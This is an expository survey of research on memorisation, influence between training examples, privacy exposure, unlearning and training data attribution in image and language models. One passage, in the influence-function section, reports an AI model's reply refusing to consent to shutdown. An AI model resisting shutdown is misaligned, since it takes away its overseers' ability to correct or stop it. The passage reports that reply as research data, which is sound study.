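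On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, TRAK's self-influence estimates were higher for birds on the unusual background. Bayat and colleagues then tried memorisation-aware training, which predicts each training example using a model that didn't train on it, then increases the loss on examples where the prediction was wrong. The table gives test accuracy overall and for the group on which the model did worst, in experiments run without giving the algorithms each example's group.

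| Dataset | Overall: standard | Overall: new method | Worst group: standard | Worst group: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.5% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 95.4% | 92.3% | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.1% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 81.3% | 85.7% | 67.2% | 68.1% |

Self-influence on Waterbirds also fell and became more even across groups. But the method gives extra weight to the hard examples, which could by itself improve results on the worst group. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from reduced memorisation.

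A memorisation score measures how much the model's answer on a training photograph depends on having trained on that photograph. It doesn't measure which features the model used to fit it, so two photographs can have the same score even if only one helps the model classify unseen photographs. A photograph of a rare dog breed helps if the model fits it using features that other dogs of the breed share, whereas a photograph of a cow on sand doesn't help if the model fits it using the pebbles.

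### Keeping the examples but discouraging memorisation

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) come closer to the direct test by leaving the training data unchanged. They give every training image a second, random label and add an extra output layer that tries to predict it from the network's last internal representation. Since the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if the representation identifies individual images. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the layer was right about 70% of the time. They then add a penalty that trains the rest of the network to make this prediction fail.

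With the best penalty on ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. The gain disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels on every pass so that no network could learn them. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that removing memorised ImageNet photographs lowers accuracy, because the photographs can be useful even if a network does better when it relies less on their individual details.

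The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell less on ciFAIR-100, a version in which Barz and Denzler replaced the test images that duplicated training images, so part of the apparent benefit of memorisation came from copies in the test set. The penalty brought no improvement on a text classification task.

These results are hard to compare with Feldman and Zhang's because the two measures of memorisation had a correlation of only 0.08 across the CIFAR-100 training images. Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman and Zhang's score measures generalisation, since it depends on whether the model could have worked out the label from other images. Two similar photographs can both leave a strong trace in the network and still have low scores, because the model can work out the label of either one from the other.

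But a network that retains a trace of an image doesn't necessarily depend on its label. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged, so the generalisation gap grew. The average memorisation score approximately equals that gap, so it must have risen even as the random labels became harder to predict. The CIFAR-100 result therefore can't show that reducing label memorisation is harmful. On ImageNet the gap shrank, so both measures moved in the same direction.

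The penalty also moved some memorisation to earlier layers instead of removing it. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last of the network's 12 blocks of layers, random labels became easier to predict from blocks 2 to 6. Penalising all 12 blocks prevented this, but test accuracy no longer improved. They suspect that the early layers need details of individual images even when the final answer doesn't depend on memorising them.

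Suppressing memorisation stopped helping when Becker and colleagues trained on smaller parts of ImageNet, even though the networks memorised more. It did help when they added wrong labels to the full dataset. They also used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training photographs. Under a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for the full dataset, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 photographs, while larger classes sometimes improved.

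## How training examples change one another's memorisation

A photograph's memorisation score depends on what else is in the training set. A picture of a rare dog has a high score if nothing else resembles it, but a low one if there is also a near-copy. Adding or removing one example can therefore change how much a model depends on another, even when its prediction for that other example stays the same.

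### Two effects of one example on another

Take two training examples, $i$ and $j$, and let $R$ be the rest of the training set. Write $a(T)$ for the probability that a model trained on the dataset $T$ predicts $j$'s label correctly. The cross-influence of $i$ on $j$ is the change in this probability when $j$ is in the training set throughout:

$$a(R\cup\{i,j\})-a(R\cup\{j\}).$$

Example $i$ can also change $j$'s self-influence, which is itself a difference between a model trained on $j$ and one trained without it. The change is a difference of differences:

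$$\big[a(R\cup\{i,j\})-a(R\cup\{i\})\big]-\big[a(R\cup\{j\})-a(R)\big].$$

Swapping the two middle terms gives

$$\text{change in } j\text{'s self-influence}=\text{cross-influence of } i \text{ on } j-\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j \text{ when } j \text{ is unseen}.$$

In a model that fits every training label, the cross-influence is zero. Whatever $i$ would teach the model about $j$ as an unseen query is then subtracted from $j$'s self-influence. The invented accuracies used earlier for two similar photographs show how this works:

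| | Trained on $j$ | Not trained on $j$ | Self-influence of $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With photograph $i$ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Without photograph $i$ | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Effect of photograph $i$ | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

When $i$ is in the training set, the model gets $j$ right even if it isn't trained on $j$. The model's answers on its training data alone would show no effect of $i$.

One training example can also raise another's self-influence. Suppose $i$ is the cat labelled "chair" and $j$ is a second picture of the same cat with the right label. Without $i$ in the training set, the model would classify $j$ correctly whether or not it trained on $j$. With $i$, it may need $j$'s own label to classify $j$ correctly, so $j$'s self-influence rises.

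### Near-duplicates in a language model

A language model rarely fits its training text exactly, so both effects can occur at once. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times on random halves of a set of 1,500 question-and-answer records. The set contained 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five, each made up of an original record and four versions with one token of the answer replaced at random.

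The records in groups had about a third of the self-influence of the unique ones, yet the model's answers to their questions were much closer to the true answers. The model had learned these records well without depending on any single copy. For example, when asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, a model trained on all the records reproduced most of the true answer but misnamed the fish wholesaler who invented it.

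To detect such groups, Meeus and colleagues divided the largest influence on a record by the second largest. This ratio, the influence margin, averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates. It separated the two kinds of record more cleanly than self-influence did.

These influences are averages over models that trained on the query and models that did not, so they don't show how much of a near-duplicate's effect is cross-influence. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) provides better evidence because it compares passages that were always in the training data. The researchers inserted synthetic passages of 100 tokens into a collection of books, fine-tuned a language model on the books, and tested how well the model's loss separated the inserted passages from similar ones left out. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

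| What they inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| The passage once | 0.59 |
| The passage and nine variants with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The passage and nine variants with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

The model had trained on the original passage in every row, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.87 is the combined cross-influence of nine near-duplicates. Software that removes only exact duplicates would leave many such variants in the training data.

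Meeus and colleagues also used the influence margin to search CIFAR-10 for natural near-duplicates. They considered only photographs with above-median self-influence. This restriction matters because when every influence on a photograph is close to zero, the ratio of the two largest is mostly noise. The six photographs with the lowest margins all had a visibly similar partner. In the most extreme case, mentioned earlier, the two largest influences were almost equal, as expected for near-copies. If two examples are identical, removing either one leaves the same dataset, so their influences on any query must be equal.

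### Easy examples and copied ones

Suppose a model gets a record right whenever its training data contain at least one of five identical copies, and each copy has an even chance of being included. A given copy makes a difference only when the other four are all missing, which happens one time in 16. Its self-influence is therefore about 0.06, although the model gets the record right 97% of the time. (The records in the GPT-Neo experiment kept about a third of their self-influence, probably because one copy wasn't enough to learn them and each further copy still helped.)

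An easy record, which the model could work out from general patterns, also has a self-influence near zero. So does a record that is too hard to learn at all. These invented accuracies show what separates the three:

| Record | Trained on it | Trained without it | Trained without it or anything similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Copied | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

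Zhang and colleagues plot self-influence against simplicity, which they define as the sum of the first two accuracies. Simplicity separates the hard record from the other two but doesn't distinguish the easy one from the copied one.

The influence of other training examples can distinguish a record that has near-copies in the training set from one that is simply easy. A few examples have unusually large influence on a copied record, while very many examples each have a small influence on an easy one. This comparison has to include models that did not train on the record. If a model trains on the record and fits its training data exactly, cross-influence is zero for both kinds of record, so the influence of near-copies appears only in models trained without it.

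Even then, the method works best for small groups. Among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between self-influence and the number of near-duplicates. They also found that documents written from a common template had little influence on one another, because so many similar documents shared the effect. Pairwise influence would therefore make a heavily copied template seem easy. In a sense it is, since wording that appears thousands of times is a general pattern. The practical difference is how many documents someone would have to remove before the model failed.

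### Removing the most exposed photographs

If near-copies can hide an example's self-influence, removing them should bring it back. Carlini and colleagues found that deleting a dataset's riskiest examples to make it safer has this effect on a large scale.

Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, using 16 GPU-seconds for each. They ranked all 50,000 training photographs by how often an attacker using membership inference would correctly guess whether a network had trained on them. The attack relies on models behaving differently with and without a photograph, so the most exposed photographs are broadly those with high self-influence. The researchers then deleted the 5,000 most exposed photographs and repeated the experiment on the rest.

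When set to wrongly flag only one non-member in 10,000, the attack originally detected 1.5% of the training photographs, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were to be kept. After the others were deleted, the detection rate for those 45,000 rose to 0.6%, which shows that a photograph's exposure depends partly on the other photographs in the training set. Carlini and colleagues named this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed photographs uncovers another.

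They tested four other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the ranking | Rank the photographs twice, using separate sets of 100,000 networks | 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed were the same |
| A smaller training set | Delete 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 least exposed | Detection hardly changed |
| Freed capacity | Put 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 photographs in place of the deleted ones | The remaining photographs stayed exposed |
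| Duplicates | Delete 5,275 duplicates first, then repeat the experiment | The effect remained |

The most informative test was of capacity, and in it the CIFAR-100 photographs did not protect the remaining photographs. If a network could memorise only a limited number of odd examples, so that deleting some made room for others, they should have filled that room, because a network can fit their random labels only by memorising them. Deleting the exposed photographs in 50 rounds of 100, with a new ranking each time, gave almost the same result as deleting them all at once.

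### Why safe photographs become exposed

Carlini and colleagues favour the explanation that a picture is unusual only relative to the other training pictures. Suppose a training set has two pictures of frogs on red leaves, one stranger than the other. The stranger picture helps a network classify the milder one, so the milder one has low self-influence. If the stranger picture is removed, the network has to learn the milder one from its own label. In the formula above, the stranger picture has a large influence on the milder one when the milder one is an unseen query, but little when it is a training example.

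To test this, they chose target photographs and looked for the neighbours that protected them. For each target $j$ and every other training photograph $i$, they computed

$$\mathrm{PrivInf}(i\to j)=\Pr[\text{the attacker is right about } j \mid i \text{ not in the training data}],$$

which is highest for the photographs whose absence exposes the target most. They then deleted the 25 highest-scoring photographs for each target. The table gives the attacker's average advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right.

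| Ten target photographs | Before | After deleting 25 others |
|---|---|---|
| Those most affected by the original deletion | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially almost undetectable | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the photographs in the top row, deleting all 5,000 had raised the advantage to 0.80. So 25 well-chosen deletions had more than half the effect of 5,000, which suggests that the protection comes from a few close neighbours. This would also explain why the CIFAR-100 photographs didn't help, as they were too unlike the CIFAR-10 ones. But the researchers chose these ten targets because they were strongly affected (leaving out any with duplicates), and the much smaller change for random targets suggests that most photographs aren't protected in this way.

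Duplicates protect each other even more strongly. For the five photographs whose exposure rose most when Carlini and colleagues removed duplicates, deleting one or two copies raised the advantage by 0.42 on average. People still can't hide a photograph by submitting it twice, because both copies are then either in the training data or missing from it, and an attacker can tell two copies from none more easily than one from none.

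Unrelated examples can affect how quickly a network memorises. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, so no photograph carried information about another's label. The networks needed fewer passes through the data when the dataset was larger. Under one training schedule, the fitted curve implies about 59 passes to reach 95% training accuracy with 3,125 photographs, and about 36 with 50,000. Larger datasets meant more parameter updates per pass, but the effect remained for random labels when the researchers kept the number of updates roughly constant. They don't know the cause. This result is about the speed of memorisation, so it is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' finding that only similar photographs change one another's final exposure.

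### Email addresses that surface after others are removed

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, looked for the onion effect in language models. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded every training address in its output. When they deleted those addresses and fine-tuned the original model again, new training addresses appeared in the output. The same prompts produced none after four rounds of deletion.

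Random variation between training runs could also cause a model to reveal new addresses. To check this, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full data, with nothing deleted, and each revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly revealed addresses had also been easier than average for the first model to predict, so it was probably already close to revealing them.

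Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas random deletions had made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. The two experiments measure different things. Membership inference compares a model trained on an example with one trained without it, so it responds to changes in self-influence. Counting the addresses a model outputs instead measures how deleting some addresses changes the model's behaviour on others that are still in its training data, which is a form of cross-influence.

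Adding addresses to a training set also led models to reveal more of the addresses already in it. Borkar and colleagues built ten training sets of increasing size, each containing all the addresses in the one before. The model trained on the largest set revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses as the model trained on the smallest. In 41 of 45 comparisons between two models, the one trained on more addresses revealed more of those in both training sets. The comparisons aren't independent, because they all come from the same ten models.

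Adding and deleting addresses can have the same result, and one possible reason is the way the models produced text. In the deletion experiment, each model gave its single most likely continuation of each prompt, so once an address was deleted, the model could produce the next most likely one instead. In the addition experiment, the models chose randomly among likely continuations, and addresses with parts in common could make one another more likely.

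Another experiment supports the role of shared parts. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that the model did not output just after training on them but did output later, after training on other text. When they removed the later text that contained matching names and repeated that stretch of training, the model output only 10 of the addresses. Some of the rest would have failed to appear anyway. In a smaller test with four addresses, the model output them only 36% of the time when the later text was replaced with other randomly chosen text.

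### What a deletion request can expose

People whose data are most exposed have the most reason to ask for deletion, but deleting their data may expose someone else's. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by having other examples deleted to make a particular person's data easier to detect. A privacy test is also valid only for the dataset it was run on. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) applies this to tests of whether a model counts as anonymous under European data protection guidelines, where a reassuring result may no longer hold after the data change.

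Training methods that limit the effect of every example may avoid the problem. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) examines a defence that filters out the most exposed examples during differentially private training on MNIST. The most exposed example was a blank image that the researchers had planted, and every attack on an ordinary digit revealed much less than the attack on that image. However, a blank image is nothing like a digit, so its presence probably did not make any digit harder to attack.

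### Untraining and unlearning

Deleting examples can also leave behind what the person wanted removed. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Let $D$ be the training data and $S$ the forget set, the examples that someone asks to have removed. In untraining, the goal is a model like one trained on $D$ without $S$. In unlearning, $S$ is treated as a sample of some behaviour or concept, and the goal is a model like one trained without any of the examples in $D$ that show it.

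Suppose five near-identical records contain a customer's address, and the customer asks a company to delete one of them. Perfect untraining produces the model that the company would have had if it had trained without that record but kept the other four. That model can probably still recite the address, because each record had low self-influence while the others were present. Unlearning the address would mean matching a model trained on none of the five. The two goals would be the same if the request had listed all five records.

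In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. For every such passage they checked, the researchers found near-duplicates in the training data.

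When any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage was deleted, about 1% of the passages survived. Many of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Such patterns were less common after the first deletion, when most of the surviving passages had been copied.

Untraining and unlearning also need different tests. If an attacker can't tell that the forget set was in the training data, that is evidence of successful untraining, but not much evidence of unlearning, because the model may have learned the behaviour from other examples. A wrong answer on the forget set doesn't prove untraining, since a model that never saw those examples may get them right.

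### Objections to the distinction

Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning by naming the retrained model that the result should match. They argue that this avoids an ambiguity in the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", which could describe either the method or the result. Both kinds of unlearning start from a set of examples, and removing those examples might change nothing or eliminate a whole concept.

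One could also object that new terms are unnecessary if every paper states its goal clearly. Those who propose the terms accept that a large field would struggle to agree on definitions, but say that agreement would help researchers compare results and choose suitable methods. They cite studies in which methods built for untraining failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples in a dataset. These failures show that the goals differ, but stating the goal clearly in each paper might have prevented the confusion just as well.

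Researchers also disagree about which goal should keep the name "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and to use words such as "suppression" or "editing" for attempts to control what a model says. They too judge deletion by comparison with a retrained model. Their example is a model trained on mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. Making the model refuse the original questions would not be enough if it kept a general skill gained from that data, unless a model retrained without the data would also have that skill.

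Retraining provides a standard only when someone can identify the examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible for very general abilities. An image classifier learns to detect edges from almost every photograph, so removing a particular set of photographs would not produce a model that had never learned to detect edges.

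## Language models and text that may already have been seen

CIFAR-10 has separate training and test photographs, so apart from some duplicates, researchers know which queries a model has seen. They often don't know this for language models, which are trained on up to trillions of tokens. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can reasonably keep benchmark questions out of so much text. Researchers call it contamination when benchmark questions get into the training data. Reworded questions in the training data can also raise a model's score, and the usual search for matching strings of words misses them.

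A query can also be partly seen during training. One of Ruis and colleagues' prompts asks for (7 − 4) × 7, which the model answers in two steps, 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. Each step could appear in a different training document even if no document contains the whole calculation.

In many attribution studies, the model itself wrote the text whose influences researchers want to trace. Such text has no known source to check an attribution against. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains that generated text may combine facts, style and structure that don't correspond to any single training example. A model also usually gives its own words a high probability, so their gradients are small, like those of training examples it has already fitted.

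### One pass through the data

Large language models often go through their training data only once. Until the update that uses a given text, that text is an unseen query, and the model's loss on it just before the update is a held-out loss. After the update, it is a training example like any other. (This assumes that no copy of the text came earlier.)

Training in a single pass also makes the order of the data matter. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, therefore study trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, a measure that dates from 2019. Instead of deleting an example from the dataset and retraining with a new random order, they ask what would happen if the same run skipped that example at the step $t$ where it was used. Every other update still uses the same data in the same order. If the original run ends with parameters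 $\theta_T$ and the altered one with $\theta_T'$, the influence on a query $q$ is

$$\ell(q;\theta_T')-\ell(q;\theta_T).$$

For example, suppose a model predicts the same number for every input. That number starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each label the model trains on. The model trains on three examples, with the labels 1, 0 and 1.

| Run | Prediction after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
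|---|---|---|---|
| All three examples | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| First example skipped | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third example skipped | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first and third examples are identical, but skipping the first lowers the final prediction by 0.125 and skipping the third by 0.375. On an unseen query with the label 1, their influences on the squared error are 0.11 and 0.42. The ordinary influence function would give them the same score because it uses only the finished model.

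Wang and colleagues estimate this influence without a second run, using

$$\eta_t\,g_q(\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]g_i(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size and $H_k$ the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$. The example's gradient at step $t$ gives its initial effect on the parameters, and each later batch multiplies that effect by one of the factors in brackets. In the three-example run every factor is one half, so the first example's initial push of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125 after two more steps. In a real network, the effect shrinks most when later batches contain similar text. An early document about quantum computing loses influence if many more follow, and keeps more of it if few do.

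The small run also shows how training on a query, here the third example, changes another example's influence on it. Just before step 3, the model has not seen the query, and the first example has moved the prediction for it from 0 to 0.25, which lowers the squared error by 0.44. After step 3, the first example accounts for only 0.125 of the prediction and lowers the error by 0.11. Training on the query has turned an out-of-sample influence into a cross-influence a quarter of the size. If step 3 had moved the prediction all the way to the label, the cross-influence would be zero.

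However, a fall in loss after an example's update doesn't measure memorisation. The error on the first example falls from 1 before its update to 0.14 at the end, but without that update it would still have fallen to 0.25, because the model learned most of what it needed from the third example.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on 1% of a text collection called the Pile and measured influence on separate validation text. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. Choosing better training batches during only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that the most important examples change during training. The paper measures how far each example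 moves the model towards its final parameters, which requires no query.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that memorisation and generalisation emerge at about the same time early in pretraining and appear to depend on each other. Knowing a model's stage of training is therefore not enough to tell whether a given answer comes from memorisation or generalisation.

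### Influence spread over many documents

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with billions of parameters. They used EK-FAC on four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries came from conversations with an AI assistant built on an even larger model. In one of these conversations, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down.

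For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages for that reply all shared short strings of words with it but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage shared few words with the reply. It came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence fell almost to zero when key phrases came in the opposite order.

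Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage had much effect on a reply. An influence of 1 on their scale multiplies the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. None of the eight queries they plotted had a passage above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that typical replies don't come from memorising a handful of passages.

That conclusion doesn't rule out widely repeated text, since each copy can have little influence, as with the news reports written from one template. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the pretraining data, so they probably missed some passages more influential than any they found.

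Ruis and colleagues used the same method to ask whether models reason by retrieving answers. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's own answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

At least one of the 500 most influential documents stated the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. In a random part of the sample, Ruis and colleagues found steps of the solution to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so a lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain why they were so rare among the most influential documents.

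But a low rank is weak evidence against recall, because calculations like 7 − 4 = 3 appear in many documents. Comparing questions gives stronger evidence. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others of the same type with different numbers. A model can't copy an answer from a document about different numbers, so these documents probably helped by showing the method. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that gave the method in code or mathematics ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Factual questions mostly had no influential documents in common.

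Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared, though some of the original correlation did seem to come from the layout of the steps. They also consider whether the models relied on rare documents missing from the sample. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but missing documents also make the factual results hard to interpret, because a ranking can't include the document a model learned a fact from if that document isn't in the sample.

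### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the sampling problem by searching all of their model's training data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. Each query was a template sentence completed with the correct answer.

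Their method, TrackStar, compares normalised gradients. It gives less weight to gradient directions common to all the queries, which would otherwise favour passages that merely resemble the queries' template. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which searches by similarity of meaning. Neither of these uses the trained model.

They scored each method on whether its top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage.

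| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

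Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved seem to have helped the model guess. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have connected the first name with Ethiopia and chosen its capital. If so, it answered correctly without copying the answer or really knowing it.

The extra training step measures the effect of training on a passage once more, not what the model learned from it the first time. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned very common facts so early that the gradients for those facts were small by the end of training, which would explain why TrackStar found fewer passages stating them. A passage can therefore rank low either because the model never learned from it or because the model had already learned its content well.

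### Training with and without the relevant text

In the studies above, nobody knew which text the models had needed. To find out, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, then trained one model on all the text and a second without the sentences that contained the pattern or facts. They took the queries that only the first model got right and checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly.

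The models had the same design as GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and made one pass through up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar query was a pair of sentences that differed in one respect, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The four patterns were:

- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself"
- words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore"
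- "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" rather than "There are all cars"
- questions such as "Which girls ran?" rather than "Which ran girls?".

A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first among up to 60 candidates in all three wordings of a question. Sindlinger and colleagues used only facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For the facts the first model knew, they removed every such sentence they could find. If a name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that contained it without the other name.

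The table gives results for the largest models. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that contained the target pattern or both names, for the best of three influence methods.

| Target | Accuracy with the target text | Accuracy without it | Queries only the first model got right | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 30% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 51% |
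| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 86% |
| "Which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Facts, mixed public texts | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 26% |

Among the influence methods, K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was usually the weakest, with a precision of 12% on reflexives. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, probably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun and the researchers identified the target sentences by their pronouns. BM25 matched the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on everything else.

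These scores come from a favourable test. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels much of the effect of shared words. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore". Someone investigating an ordinary reply has no matching incorrect version to use for this subtraction.

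The search for facts was also easier than it would be in practice. It covered all the removed sentences for a fact but only 5 million other sentences, under 3% of the rest of the Wikipedia corpus. Precision in the top ten would probably be lower if the search covered more of the corpus.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Normalising the gradients gives a single name great weight in a very short sentence, so fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top results.

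Even the successful matches often depended on particular words. When K-FAC retrieved a sentence with a reflexive, that sentence contained the same pronoun as the query 96% of the time. Precision on reflexives and "which" questions was only slightly higher for queries the model had learned from the target text than for the rest. If a method finds matching sentences almost as often when the model didn't learn from them, a match is weak evidence that those sentences caused the model's behavior.

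The factual results show how hard it is to tell where an answer came from. The first Wikipedia model got 659 of the facts right, and the second still got 398 of those right after the sentences had been removed from its training data. Those 398 answers may have come from general associations, or from sentences that the filter missed because they used other forms of the names. The second model also got 158 facts right that the first did not. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name such as Warsaw can stop it from competing with the right answer to other questions. But they trained each model only once, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

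The grammar filters were imperfect too. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "there" with a quantifier caught 78% of the sentences it should have, which may be why accuracy on that pattern hardly fell.

### Learning a pattern from sentences that lack it

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether the apparent misses matter. They used EK-FAC to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns, excluded the sentences that contained each pattern and removed the 60,000 most influential of those left. They then trained new models from scratch on the remaining data, with the same initial parameters and data order.

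Removing the sentences chosen for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every pattern in all five models tested, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points, so they weren't just generally useful. Removing sentences that BM25 chose for sharing words with the queries had a smaller effect.

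For five patterns, enough sentences contained the pattern itself that Dai and colleagues could remove 60,000 of those instead, and this did less damage. The comparison isn't quite even, because they picked these sentences at random and the others for their influence. It still shows that a document can matter to an answer without containing anything the model could have copied.

Dai and colleagues measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used for the ranking, so the result doesn't depend on the particular queries. But both sets came from the same templates and a small vocabulary, so some of the removed sentences may have taught the models to handle those templates rather than the grammar.

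### Telling copying from generalising

A highly ranked document could be the source of a copied answer or one of many examples of a method, or its rank could be an estimation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did badly in most of their tests. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that results from one family of methods may be incomplete, and that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

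It also matters what is known about the query:

| Study | Query | Was it in the training data? | Text searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Often an AI assistant's reply | Unknown for most replies | Part of the pretraining data |
| Ruis and colleagues | The model's own answer | Some facts and steps were; whole answers unknown | A sample of 5 million documents |
| Chang and colleagues | A fact in a fixed wording | Most of the facts were; exact wording unknown | All 365 million passages |
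| Sindlinger and colleagues | A test sentence or fact | Related text present for one model, mostly removed for the other | 5 million sentences, plus those about each fact |
| Dai and colleagues | Pairs of test sentences | Pattern present in the full corpus; exact sentences unknown | All 2.4 million sentences |

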